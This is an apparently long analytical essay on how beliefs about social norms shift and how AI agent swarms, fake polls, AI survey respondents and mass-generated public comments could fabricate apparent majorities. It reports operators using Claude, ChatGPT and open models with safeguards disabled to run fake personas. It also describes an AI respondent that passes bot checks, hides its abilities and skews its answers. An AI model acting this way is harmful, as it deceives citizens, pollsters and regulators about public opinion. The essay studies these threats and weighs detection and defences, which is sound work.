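The prediction was right for 23 of the 24 societies in the first four rows. Students who could set the penalty raised it over time, especially after paying a lot for mismatches, and so helped preserve a norm that was costing them money.

All the students knew how preferences were shifting, so pluralistic ignorance could not explain why the baseline societies stayed with blue. The poll probably worked because it gave everyone the same reason, at the same moment, to expect others to switch. Instant information about behaviour instead reduced the number of attempts to start a change, perhaps because would-be leaders could see at once that nearly everyone was still choosing blue. With only six societies per condition, however, a difference between three changes and none could be due to chance.

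### Court rulings

In these games, a player who changes colour or name usually does so for the money. Outside the laboratory, people also have their own opinions, which can stay the same while their beliefs about norms change. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, surveyed 1,063 people five times around the US Supreme Court's June 2015 ruling that same-sex couples could marry. After the ruling, people gave higher estimates of how many Americans supported same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes did not reliably change. *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe*, a Behavioral Scientist article from the same research group, reports this pattern among both liberals and conservatives.

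In a separate experiment before the Supreme Court's ruling on gay marriage, Tankard and Paluck showed participants an invented expert opinion that a favourable decision was either very likely or very unlikely. Those who read that it was very likely perceived more public support for gay marriage, and their own attitudes were also more favourable. Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms* quotes Tankard as saying that attitudes did not change in the longer study because people's opinions are tied to their other views, such as religious ones.

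Attitudes may still follow over a longer period. According to McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S*, anti-gay bias declined more sharply in states that had passed their own legislation. But those states may have been changing faster for other reasons, and the survey conducted around the ruling ended only four weeks after it.

The survey had no comparison group that hadn't heard about the ruling, so it can't show whether people responded to the Court itself or to the celebrations that followed. Some evidence comes from a later ruling, in 2022, when the Court ended the constitutional right to abortion against majority opinion. In *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, Clark, Paluck and colleagues asked Americans how many others supported legal abortion, once after a draft of the decision leaked and again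 after the official ruling. Perceived support moved in the opposite direction from the ruling, rising by 2.4 percentage points among people who answered both times and by 2.0 points in separate samples.

Clark and colleagues think the visible opposition explains this. Protests were prominent in the news, and polls showing majority support for legal abortion spread widely on Twitter. Because they first asked about perceived norms after the leak, they may have missed an earlier shift. The comparison shows that an official decision doesn't always move beliefs about norms in its own direction. It doesn't prove that public reaction matters more than the Court's authority, because the two rulings also differed in other ways.

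### Election results and public xenophobia

An election counts secret votes, so its result is unusually good evidence of private opinion. In 2016, Donald Trump won the Pittsburgh metropolitan area, while Hillary Clinton won the county that contains the city. For *From Extreme to Mainstream*, Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020) recruited 1,600 people from the area in 2018. Half read about Trump's win in the metropolitan area, and half read about Clinton's win in the county.

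Participants could then earn an extra dollar by letting the researchers donate to a strongly anti-immigration organisation. Half of each group read that their decision would stay anonymous. The other half read a description suggesting that their names might appear next to their decisions on a website open to other local participants. The researchers did not publish any names.

When decisions were private, 30% of those who had read about Clinton's win authorised the donation, as did 31% of those who had read about Trump's. When decisions seemed public, the figures were 20% and 33%. Reading about Trump's win removed people's reluctance to donate in view of others, without making them more willing to donate in private. It also raised their average estimate of the share of local voters who agreed with an anti-immigrant statement, from 42.6% to 50.1%.

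The researchers asked for these estimates after the donation, so some people may have adjusted them to justify their choice. The comparison also doesn't show whether news of Trump's win reduced the stigma or news of Clinton's win increased it. An earlier experiment by the same team suggests that Trump's win reduced it. Before the 2016 election, people who had received no news of Trump's popularity donated less when someone could observe them. After his victory, that difference disappeared.

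To measure punishment, the researchers ran another experiment in which they asked 1,830 Democrats to divide $2 between themselves and someone who had made the donation. The Democrats gave an average of 88 cents to a person who had donated publicly in an area that Trump had won, and between 78 and 81 cents in the other conditions. In the first case, 8% gave nothing, compared with 18–22% in the other conditions. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that Democrats were more lenient because such a donor might have been conforming. If so, people are punished less for expressing a view that appears popular, even by those who reject it.

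For manipulation, the sobering detail is that nobody had to lie. A choice between two true facts moved perceived consensus by 7.5 percentage points.

### What makes a norm belief stable

Direct experience of other people's opinions should reduce how far a person's estimate first shifts. An office worker who dislikes the evening rule and knows nobody else's view would estimate opposition at 2/3, or 67%, using the formula from the discussion of false consensus. A colleague who knows 20 honest opinions including their own, 14 of them against the rule, would estimate 15/22, or 68%. If both then encounter five invented supporters of the rule, the isolated worker's estimate falls to 2/8, or 25%, while the experienced colleague's falls to 15/27, or 56%, which is still a majority. This protection disappears if the people the colleague knows were hiding what they thought, and experience would then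 make a false belief harder to correct.

Heavy penalties for dissent keep behaviour stable and hide the opinions that could correct people's beliefs. In Andreoni's games, a larger penalty raised the tipping threshold. Kuran's theory adds that a norm held up by fear can collapse quickly if people start to think that dissent has become safer. Observers therefore can't tell from stable behaviour alone how such a norm would respond to a small change in perceived opposition.

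A trusted source should shift beliefs about norms more, but people have to trust it to show what others think. Someone may accept that the Supreme Court decides what the law is without treating its decision as a measure of public opinion. The election result in Pittsburgh needed less interpretation, though people still had to infer views on immigration from votes for a candidate.

Repeated exposure affects how long a change lasts. Centola's converts went back to the old name after repeatedly meeting players who used it. Opower's savings also faded between letters. A single message can have a lasting effect if later experience doesn't contradict it, which may be why the Saudi men still gave higher estimates of their neighbours' support months after learning the true number.

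Whether a correction works may depend on whether the group has already tipped. In Centola's model, if the accomplices were removed early, the other players would forget the new name within about 12 rounds. Once everyone had adopted it, removing the accomplices would change nothing, because the remaining players would keep using it with one another. In the simulations in *Conditions for the Emergence of Shared Norms in Populations with Incompatible Preferences*, a majority behaviour can also persist for very long periods after it has stopped serving a purpose. The idea that late corrections fail is still a prediction from models, since Centola and colleagues did not test removing their accomplices, and the studies of rulings and elections did not test a correction either.

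### Thresholds in whole societies

Centola and colleagues warn that the well-known 25% figure is not universal. In their model, it changes with how many past interactions people remember. Andreoni's thresholds ranged from 23% to 43% because the researchers chose different benefits and penalties. Nobody knows the equivalent payoffs for a norm about immigration or abortion.

Centola's players also had no attachment to the name they gave a face. Real people may resist a change for religious or moral reasons, or because their friends would reject them. When Centola and colleagues added a preference for the established name to their model, the minority needed to change the norm grew only slightly, but this was a simulation and the preference was mild. Players could also switch names immediately. *Time Lag and Communication in Changing Unpopular Norms* found in an experiment that a delay between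 deciding to support a change and making it made an unpopular norm less likely to be replaced.

The games also mixed everyone at random, so a minority of 25% made up about a quarter of everyone's encounters. In a country, the same minority could be nearly absent from one town and dominate another. Online, a much smaller but more active minority could write a quarter of all posts. Centola's experiment did not test whether a quarter of the posts would have the same effect as a quarter of the people.

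## How AI agents could fabricate a majority

In Centola's experiment, changing a group's convention took about one accomplice for every three ordinary players. Recruiting people on that scale for a real campaign would be expensive. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) argues that AI agents could now act as the accomplices cheaply enough to change what large populations take to be the majority view. Andrea Baronchelli, who worked on Centola's experiment, is also a co-author of this article. The article does not report an experiment, and it calls these harms "conditional claims that may materialize".

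### From bots to swarms

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

- keep lasting identities and memories
- coordinate towards shared goals while varying their tone and content
- adapt in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to people's responses
- need very little human oversight
- can work across several platforms.

The office of 100 people would be a poor target, because staff would notice a colleague nobody had met. Fake colleagues would be harder to spot in a company with 10,000 staff and an online forum where people write under nicknames. An older kind of bot might post "The evening rule works!" on that forum every hour. A swarm could instead pose as a night-shift worker, a new parent and a recent graduate, each with a history of posts about other things, who each come to support the rule for a different reason.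 When a real employee objected, they could respond to that particular objection.

The result would be synthetic consensus, in which coordinated AI agents create the false appearance that many independent people agree. Independence matters because it determines how much a reader can learn from the comments. By the formula from the discussion of false consensus, a reader who knows only that ten colleagues support the rule should estimate its support at (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92%. If one colleague wrote all ten comments, the reader has learned only one opinion and should estimate (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 67%. If the writer doesn't work at the company, the reader has learned nothing about colleagues' opinions and should stay at 50%.

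Schroeder and colleagues are especially concerned about agents that spread the same view in communities that usually disagree. Readers who see support from both left and right might conclude that the view is popular everywhere. Agreement between people with little in common is normally good evidence that they formed their views independently, so faking it could mislead readers more than adding ten more voices on one side.

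### The argument in five premises

The case for worrying about synthetic consensus depends on five premises:

1. People infer what most others think from the opinions they see.
2. AI agents can supply opinions that pass as those of independent people.
3. These opinions reach enough people.
4. People whose beliefs about the norm change also change what they do.
5. The change lasts.

The first, fourth and fifth are about human psychology, and researchers can study them without AI. The first has the best support, since Weaver's students and some of Donati and Song's participants changed their estimates of public opinion after reading a few comments. Schroeder and colleagues make the stronger claim that citizens update their opinions "according to peer norms more than evidence", which Donati and Song's results don't establish.

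The fourth premise holds in some places. Men in Riyadh and residents of Pittsburgh acted differently after learning what others thought, but the average effect across many studies of norm messages is close to zero. Evidence for the fifth premise is thin and mixed, and some effects of norm messages faded quickly. Schroeder and colleagues reply that a swarm could stay in a community around the clock and change the discussion gradually, rather than send a single message and leave, but nobody has yet tested this on people over a long period.

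All five premises have to hold at once, so the final effect can be much smaller than any single step suggests. Suppose that agents reach 2,000 of the company's 10,000 staff, half of those people take them for real colleagues, a tenth of that half start answering evening messages, and half of those who start are still doing so six months later. That leaves 50 people, or 0.5% of the staff. Even a group this small could matter, since one person was enough to decide whether Granovetter's crowd rioted. The outcome depends on how many others would start answering evening messages once those 50 did.

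### Passing for independent people

To fabricate a majority, AI agents need accounts that each look human and don't appear to be connected. There is much stronger evidence that they can make accounts look human. Schroeder and colleagues cite research in which language models cheaply produced falsehoods that people rated as more human-like than ones written by humans, and other work showing that a propaganda operation could use AI to publish more without losing credibility. Language models have also changed deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings, but a persuasive argument from one chatbot does not make its view look popular.

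Operators have also become better at giving fake accounts a backstory. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes "full-stack synthetic personas", which combine AI-generated profile photos, videos of the same invented person, biographies and research articles. A Russian network used them to pose as analysts, journalists and former government employees linked to a fabricated think tank, the "International Burke Institute".

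A reader who sees three or four such accounts under a post is unlikely to notice that they belong together. The platform can see every account and when each one posts, so it can look for behaviour that would be rare among strangers. Suppose 50 employees each mention the evening rule in about one hour out of 50. If they act independently, on average one person will mention it each hour. The chance that ten or more will do so in a given hour is about 1 in 20 million, so ten people mentioning it in the same hour would be suspicious.

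But real people aren't fully independent either. If management announces at noon that the rule will be extended to weekends, ten employees might complain within the hour. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that genuine grassroots movements often come in bursts and are hard to tell from a swarm. Varied wording and timing also weaken the similarities that older detectors relied on. To change anyone's estimate, though, the agents have to promote the same view in places where the same people will read them. That requires some coordination, although a swarm might spread it thinly enough over time to resemble ordinary agreement.

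A judgement that a single short message came from a language model is unreliable evidence of a campaign. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) tested whether combining many such judgements across users, periods and topics gives stronger evidence. When Grimme mixed messages from a GPT model into real social media data, the method detected the clear cases of small coordinated campaigns. It also found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity in data from the 2024 US presidential election. The election result is harder to trust because, unlike in the first test, Grimme had no record of which messages were artificial.

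Meta found the networks in its report through behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts, and it is fairly confident that these methods still work against operations that use AI. Meta has much more data than any outside researcher, but its report covers only the networks it caught, so the report can't show what share of swarms Meta finds.

Schroeder and colleagues therefore don't expect detection to stop every swarm, but they want it to make campaigns more expensive and more likely to be exposed. They recommend outside audits because fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that earn platforms money. They also propose stronger proof that an account belongs to a person. This would directly undermine the second premise, but many people have no identity documents, dissidents and whistleblowers may need to stay anonymous, and verified accounts can be hijacked.

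### Reaching enough people

Even perfectly convincing agents have no effect if nobody reads their posts. The usual example is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose staff ran fake American accounts on Twitter before the 2016 presidential election. According to Schroeder and colleagues, only 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

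The study behind these figures, by Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023), counted an exposure each time a post appeared in a user's feed. If 1% of users received 70% of the exposures, the other 99% shared the remaining 30%. The average user in the first group therefore had about 231 times as many exposures as the average user in the second ((0.70/0.01)/(0.30/0.99) ≈ 231). A single post among the thousands someone sees in an election year is unlikely to change their idea of what most Americans think.

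Schroeder and colleagues reply that reliance on human labour limited the campaign. People had to write the posts, run the accounts and work out what was effective, which made it expensive and slow to improve. They add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, so opinions and turnout may not be the right measure of its success.

The reply is only partly convincing. Lowering the cost of writing doesn't by itself bring new readers. If the agency had posted ten times as much to the same followers, most of the extra posts would have gone to the same 1%. Agents might change the distribution by joining conversations that strangers are already reading, since an agent that replies under a popular post needs no followers of its own. Schroeder and colleagues also expect agents to map social networks, look for receptive communities and learn from people's reactions. These abilities are reasons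 to think a swarm could reach more people than the Russian campaign did, but they don't show that any swarm has.

The 2016 result is about people's own opinions and whether they voted, so it doesn't show whether heavily exposed users changed their estimates of what other Americans thought.

A small number of accounts may be enough if few people write in the discussion they join. Suppose 500 of the company's 10,000 staff write about the evening rule on the forum, 350 against it and 150 in favour. Adding 200 agents that post in favour, equal to 2% of the staff, makes the discussion look evenly split, with 350 accounts on each side. If each agent posts five times as often as a real employee, and readers count posts instead of people, as Lee and colleagues' participants seemed to do, 40 agents have the same effect.

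In 2019, before chatbots were widespread, Björn Ross (not the Ross who named the false consensus effect) and colleagues reached a similar number with a computer model of the spiral of silence. Their simulated users gained or lost confidence depending on whether the opinions around them matched their own, and fell silent if their confidence dropped too far, but the bots never did. In a highly polarised network, bots making up 2–4% of participants were enough to tip the climate of opinion towards their side in about two out of three cases, depending on how densely connected the network was and where the bots were in it.

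The model is historically useful because it shows how little a manipulator might need if the early premises hold, but it doesn't test those premises. The simulated users took every bot for a real participant, and the bots were part of the same network as everyone else. The users also went quiet when they met opposition, unlike some people in Donati and Song's Facebook experiment.

The number of accounts that 2–4% represents also depends on the size of the group. On a platform with 100 million users, 2% would be two million accounts, far more than any operator described below is known to have run. In a local group with 5,000 members, it would be 100. A campaign to change beliefs about a town, a profession or a religious community therefore looks more feasible than one to change beliefs about a whole country.

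### Operations in 2025 and 2026

Operators have already used language models for much of this work. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a commercial influence service had misused its model Claude. Candid.Technology's *Anthropic's Claude AI exploited to for hundreds of fake political personas* reports that the service created more than 100 personas to promote its clients' political views, and that these personas engaged with thousands of real accounts. The operators used Claude to write posts and to decide when each persona should comment, like or share.

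OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. Operators in one group posed as Americans from various backgrounds and generated comments blaming data centres for rising electricity bills. They attached the comments to genuine news stories and drew on a concern many Americans already had. In the other group, one user asked for large batches of short, colloquial comments and described the accounts they ran as a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated commenters who flood a platform.

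Most of the posts OpenAI found received little or no engagement. OpenAI placed the second operation in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which rates influence operations by how far they spread, because it had stayed on one platform and found no wider audience. The company has an interest in discrediting foreign critics of data centres, but this gives it little reason to understate their reach.

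Every network described in Meta's August report used generative AI in some form, if only to make profile photos. One commercial operation based in Israel ran groups of automated accounts that wrote relevant comments under its main accounts' posts to make the main accounts look popular. The topics it covered for clients included French local elections and politics in Togo and Gabon, and some of its bots posted about the New York mayoral race in local Facebook groups.

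In September, the *New York Times* article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) described operations closer to a swarm. Iran, China and groups in Israel used Chinese open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts, with little human involvement. In most cases, the operators had turned off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from doing this.

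A reprint of the article, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), adds that officials and researchers considered the Iranian and Chinese campaigns state-backed and traced two Israeli ones to private companies. One of the companies, IntelEye of Tel Aviv, reportedly used agents to create thousands of accounts that replied to posts about Israel's coming election. The accounts both supported and opposed Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, which would not have made either side look like a majority unless each side's replies reached a different audience.

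| Operation | Fake accounts | Recorded audience |
|---|---|---|
| Influence service using Claude | More than 100 personas | Contact with thousands of real accounts |
| Chinese comments on data centres and tariffs | Number not given | Little or no engagement for most posts |
| Israeli influence service in Meta's report | 1,259 accounts and 4 Pages | About 248,000 followers on Instagram and 32,500 on Facebook |
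| Iranian network aimed at the United States | 35 accounts | About 79,400 followers on Instagram |
| Russian "Burke Institute" | 15 accounts and 9 Pages | About 200 followers each on Facebook and Instagram |
| IntelEye | Thousands of accounts | Not given |

It is less certain how autonomous these campaigns were than that they existed. The *New York Times* article relies largely on unnamed officials and researchers, who also called the campaigns crude. The Iranian campaign it describes is probably the one in Meta's report, since both mention memes, tagged journalists and politicians, anti-Republican posts and almost 80,000 followers. But Meta reports only that some of that network's content was AI-generated. None of the nine case summaries in Meta's report covers a Chinese network.

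Other observers see less change. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop* found that inauthentic Russian and Chinese accounts on X halved their number of posts between 2024 and 2026. Each country kept between 5,000 and 11,000 accounts active, and operators mostly reused old accounts instead of having agents open new ones. This suggests that two of the most active countries had not switched to swarms, at least among the accounts the company could identify. It doesn't contradict the reports about Iranian and Israeli operators on several platforms.

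Open models also remove one way of catching operators. OpenAI could read what its users had asked for, including work reports they had uploaded, and a tip from OpenAI led Meta to the Burke Institute network. When operators run a model on their own computers, no AI company has such records or can shut the model down, so more of the detection is left to the platforms.

Some recent operations have faked popularity without faking opinions. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report from October that Russian operators were using bots to inflate view counts before the US midterm elections. The videos included AI-fabricated clips of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher attacking Democrats. Like Geber and Stahel's "most read" label, a high view count indicates attention rather than approval, so false views may matter more if they lead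 a platform to recommend the video to real people. Other Russian operators have spread the results of surveys with leading questions as trustworthy statistics.

### Activity is not effect

This evidence shows that operators are trying and that AI helps them do more, but not that anyone changed their mind about what most people think. DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains unclear whether those campaigns influence public opinion. Some uses she describes are closer to office work than to running a swarm of AI agents. For example, Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns and to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral.

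Follower counts are weak evidence that an operation changed people's beliefs about what others think. The Israeli service in Meta's report used fake accounts to boost its main ones, so some of its 248,000 Instagram followers may have been fake. The 1,044 Instagram accounts that Meta removed could make up at most 0.4% of those followers, but others may have been fake accounts from elsewhere. Real followers may have come for the memes and never wondered how many Americans or French people shared the accounts' views. Those who did change their estimate of that number might have done so because of the news.

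A convincing study would survey similar people who had and had not encountered the accounts, and ask them about their own opinions and what they think others' opinions are. None of the reports in the table includes such a survey. Low engagement suggests that the Chinese comments had little effect, but people can read a comment without responding to it. The Iranian and Israeli networks appear to have had real audiences, judging by their follower counts, but their effect on perceived consensus is unknown.

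### When people expect bots

Readers may protect themselves by distrusting what they see. *Чому люди бачать ботів там, де їх немає* ("Why people see bots where there are none"), an October 2026 article on the Ukrainian site Texty, describes a 2023 study from Indiana University. Participants struggled to tell real from artificial activity but overestimated how well they could. They also overestimated how common bots were and thought bots influenced other people more easily than themselves.

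How much distrust helps depends on what people suspect. If the reader who sees ten comments supporting the evening rule suspects that half of all accounts are bots, they might count each comment as half a person. Their estimate would then fall only from 92% to (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 86%.

Suppose the reader instead thinks it equally likely beforehand that the comments come from ten real colleagues or from one outsider who wants to promote the rule. The outsider would always produce ten supportive comments. Ten random colleagues would all agree only about once in 11 times, if every level of support was equally likely to begin with. The odds are then 11 to 1 that an outsider wrote the comments, and the reader's estimate should be

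(11/12) × 50% + (1/12) × 92% ≈ 53%

Suspecting coordination therefore protects readers far better than vaguely believing that bots are everywhere. But few people reason this way. The Texty article does not report whether participants who expected many bots gave less weight to the opinions they read.

Distrust can also be one-sided. The Texty article points out that people can dismiss a political opponent as a bot without considering their argument. It quotes DiResta on a popular but unproven story that Ukrainian strikes on Russian data centres had silenced Russian bots. She thinks it appealed to people partly because it supported the comforting belief that their political opponents aren't real.

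This kind of suspicion can produce a false majority without any agents. Suppose a supporter of the evening rule reads ten genuine comments, three in favour and seven against. If they count everyone equally, including themselves, they would estimate support at (4 + 1)/(11 + 2), or 38%. If they count each critic as a tenth of a person because they suspect the critics may be bots, the estimate becomes (4 + 1)/(4.7 + 2), or 75%.

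Schroeder and colleagues add that some operators might welcome exposure, because news of a swarm makes people doubt genuine opinions too. Whereas synthetic consensus is meant to lead people to a belief the operator chose, this doubt would only make the true norm harder to learn. Users might then retreat to private groups, which Schroeder and colleagues regard as safer in some ways but less likely to expose people to other views. Employees who left the company forum for their team's chat would meet fewer invented colleagues, but they would also hear less from the other 9,900 people who work under the same rule.

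## Polls and public comments as checks on perceived opinion

Readers who can't tell which comments are real can still learn what most people think from a poll run by someone they trust. A fake poll can mislead people directly, and once exposed it can also make them trust honest polls less. The office worker who half trusted the ballot (*w* = 0.5) raised their guess about opposition to the evening rule from 30% to 50%. If staff had just learned that someone rigged an earlier ballot, *w* might be 0.1, and the same true result would raise the guess only to 34%.

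### Invented polls

In August 2026, a previously unknown firm called Median Strategies published polls of three American elections without interviewing anyone. One put Los Angeles Mayor Karen Bass about 12 points ahead of her challenger, Nithya Raman. Mediaite's *21-Year-Old Reveals Himself as Author of Widely Reported Fake Election Polls* mentions another that put Nevada's governor five points ahead. The third gave Francesca Hong a 23-point lead in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, which David Crowley won by half a point.

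The Los Angeles poll included one sentence on its method, and Median had 21 followers on X, according to NOTUS's *Fake Poll Showing LA Mayor Karen Bass Leading Was a 'Social Experiment'*. Bass still shared it as evidence that her campaign was "gaining momentum", and the *California Post* reported it. Mountain View Voice (2026) reports that it also fooled several local television and radio stations. Spencer Pratt, who had lost in the first round, spread it further by ridiculing the claim that 85.23% of his voters now backed Bass, in a post that drew 5,000 reposts. The Wisconsin figure was less surprising because most observers already considered Hong the favourite, according to Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026).

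After a *Los Angeles Times* reporter asked to speak to its pollster, Median withdrew the polls and called them a "social experiment". A 21-year-old recent graduate then told the *Guardian* that he had run the firm alone and built its website with AI. AI helped him make a one-person operation look like a company, though he could have made up the numbers without it.

The main poll aggregators, which collect and average other firms' polls, did not list Median. Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet (2026) explain in *What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted* that the *New York Times* and the site FiftyPlusOne had asked who ran the firm and got no answer. The only hint of an effect on beliefs, also from this article, is that the price of a contract on Bass winning rose from about 63 to 65 cents on the betting site Kalshi shortly after the false figures appeared. That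 price reflects a few traders' views of the outcome, and nobody asked voters how much support they thought Bass had.

Two months later, a more careful fraud got past the aggregators. Wedgewood Polls answered their questions about its staff, methods and funding, and both the *New York Times* and FiftyPlusOne listed its polls. *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data* (Radcliffe, Morris and Burton, 2026) describes how FiftyPlusOne became suspicious of a Mississippi poll and asked for the raw data. Online samples of volunteers rarely match the population before pollsters adjust them, but 67% of Wedgewood's respondents were white and 31% were Black, fairly close to the state's make-up. FiftyPlusOne paid $900 for 600 interviews through the survey company Wedgewood claimed to have used, and its own sample was 48% white and 48% Black. The identification numbers in Wedgewood's file also didn't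 follow that company's usual pattern. When FiftyPlusOne asked for comment, Wedgewood admitted that it had fabricated data.

RealClearPolitics used a cruder test that worked better. According to *Another fraudulent pollster is out of business* (Clement, 2026), it never listed Wedgewood because the pollster had no track record and named no staff on its website. But that rule also excludes honest new pollsters, and naming staff doesn't guarantee that a pollster is legitimate, since Wedgewood gave FiftyPlusOne two names when asked.

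By then, chatbots were also repeating the false figures. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) monitored seven AI and search services on 63 competitive races and found Wedgewood's polls in answers about 15 of them. A voter who compared a chatbot's answer with an aggregator could therefore have seen the same fake poll in both and thought the sources were independent.

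### False respondents in real surveys

An honest pollster can also publish a false result if some of the respondents are fake. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI respondent that took on an invented age, income, education and home state, and remembered its earlier answers. It made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts at questions designed to catch bots and careless people (20 questions, each asked 300 times). It also usually declined tasks that would have revealed abilities beyond a human's.

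Westwood then told the AI respondent to favour one party. It still reported its assigned party affiliation, so the sample would have looked politically normal, but its other answers changed. The share choosing a Republican for president in 2028 was 38% without the instruction, 97% when the AI was told to favour Republicans, and 1% when it was told to favour Democrats.

Only a few such answers are needed to reverse a close result. If *n* real people give one side a lead of *L*, and someone adds *k* false answers for the other side, the lead becomes

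(*nL* − *k*) / (*n* + *k*)

and changes hands once *k* exceeds *nL*. Westwood looked at seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents. Between 10 and 52 false answers would have changed who was ahead, and 55 to 97 would have moved the new result outside the margin of error. On a sample of average size, 10 to 52 answers correspond to leads of 0.6 to 3.3 points, so the numbers are small because the race was close.

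Many norms have much larger majorities behind them. This is how many false answers it would take to make a majority view look like a minority one in a survey of 1,500 real people who all answer yes or no:

| True share who hold the view | Lead (points) | False answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2 | More than 30 |
| 55% | 10 | More than 150 |
| 70% | 40 | More than 600 |
| 87% | 74 | More than 1,110 |

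The last row uses the level of support for women's work among the men surveyed in Riyadh. Thirty false answers would reduce 70% only to 68.6%.

Averaging several polls gives only limited protection against manipulation. Westwood simulated an attacker who gets into five of ten polls and adds fewer than 30 answers to each sample of 1,500. Each affected poll shifts by up to 2 points, so no single poll stands out. The average shifts by up to 1 point, which is enough to make a narrow lead look like a tie.

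Several survey researchers think Westwood overstated the danger. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that completing a survey when someone supplies the link is much easier than avoiding removal from a managed panel, a pool of people whom a company repeatedly invites to surveys. These companies track members' devices and behaviour and look for accounts that resemble one another. Rothschild and colleagues also object that nobody can check Westwood's result because he withheld the code. One of them works for the survey company Prolific, and another used to advise it.

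A Prolific-funded study looked for AI respondents in actual surveys. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In a separate test, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. The flagged responses were poor, which suggests they came from old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots, since the chatbots the researchers tested did better than people on nearly every measure of quality.

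The detector raised no false alarms among 124 people, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.4%, so the flagged responses from the 12 companies could all have come from humans. The detector may also miss agents built to avoid it, and Westwood complains that outside researchers can't test it. The study still makes it unlikely that ordinary chatbots had flooded the main panels. It provides less evidence about a targeted attack, which would need only a few dozen accounts in the right survey.

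### Fake comments in public consultations

Anyone can comment on a planned rule in a public consultation. US regulators must consider the arguments but need not follow the majority. Even so, politicians and journalists often treat the number of comments as a sign of public opinion.

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. The New York Attorney General's office concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies funded a campaign that produced 8.5 million comments supporting repeal, using real people's names without their consent. Another 9.3 million fake comments opposed repeal under invented names, and a 19-year-old student submitted 7.7 million of those.

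Among the fake comments on the repeal of net neutrality, 52% opposed it. In *Filtering Out the Bots*, Ryan Singel of Stanford (2018) found that 99.7% of about 800,000 uniquely worded comments opposed repeal. In a University of Maryland poll, 83% of voters opposed it after reading arguments from both sides. The fake comments therefore made a large majority look narrow, while the individually written comments exaggerated it, because nearly everyone who cared enough to write opposed repeal.

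Language models have made unique wording poor evidence that a person wrote a comment. In 2019 the Harvard student Max Weiss used an early model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. He submitted them to the federal website, where they made up more than half of all comments. People who tried to distinguish the generated comments from human ones did no better than chance. Weiss then told the agency what he had done and withdrew the comments.

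A larger case followed in June 2025, when the board of Southern California's air quality agency rejected rules meant to reduce sales of gas furnaces and water heaters. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in 2026 that the board had received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that sells AI-assisted advocacy campaigns. When agency staff contacted a few of the supposed senders, at least three said they hadn't sent a comment. Staff contacted too few people to estimate how many of the comments were false, and it is unknown whether the comments decided the vote.

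An AI-written comment can express a real person's opinion. If 20,000 residents had each asked a chatbot to put their objection into words, the number of opponents would have been right, though the board might have overestimated how much effort each had made. A regulator needs to know whether a real person agreed to each comment, and it could estimate how many did by asking a random sample of senders. If 40 out of 100 disowned their comments, roughly 40% of the total would be suspect, though people who didn't reply would leave some doubt.

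### What the safeguards cost

The best protection against false respondents is a probability sample, in which researchers choose at random whom to ask, for example from a list of addresses, instead of letting people volunteer. If an attacker controlled 10,000 of a country's 130 million addresses, a random sample of 1,500 would on average include 0.12 of them. Westwood considers such samples likely to be immune. A person chosen at random could still let a chatbot answer, but *Public opinion trends in American society* notes that this concern nearly disappears in face-to-face interviews.

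Random selection is expensive, and many of those selected refuse. In-person interviews also reduce privacy. Asch's students made far fewer errors when they wrote their answers than when they said them aloud, and people may likewise hide an unpopular opinion from a stranger at the door. In-person interviews are the best way to keep machines out of a poll, but they could bring back preference falsification when people are afraid to question a norm.

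Identity checks are cheaper, but they establish who owns an account, not who wrote the answers. Prolific advertises its participants as "100% human, ID-checked", but *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a pilot study there tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question, though some may have had innocent reasons. Owners can also sell their accounts. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a trade on Facebook in Mechanical Turk worker numbers. The checks also exclude people without identity documents, and participants may be less frank if they fear that someone could connect their answers to their names.

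Proof of personhood is meant to avoid that last problem. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024) propose that a trusted body, such as a government office, give each person one digital credential. The holder can prove to a website that they have a valid credential without revealing which one. Each website sees a different code for that person, but the code stays the same every time they use that site. A regulator could then accept only one comment per person without learning anyone's name.

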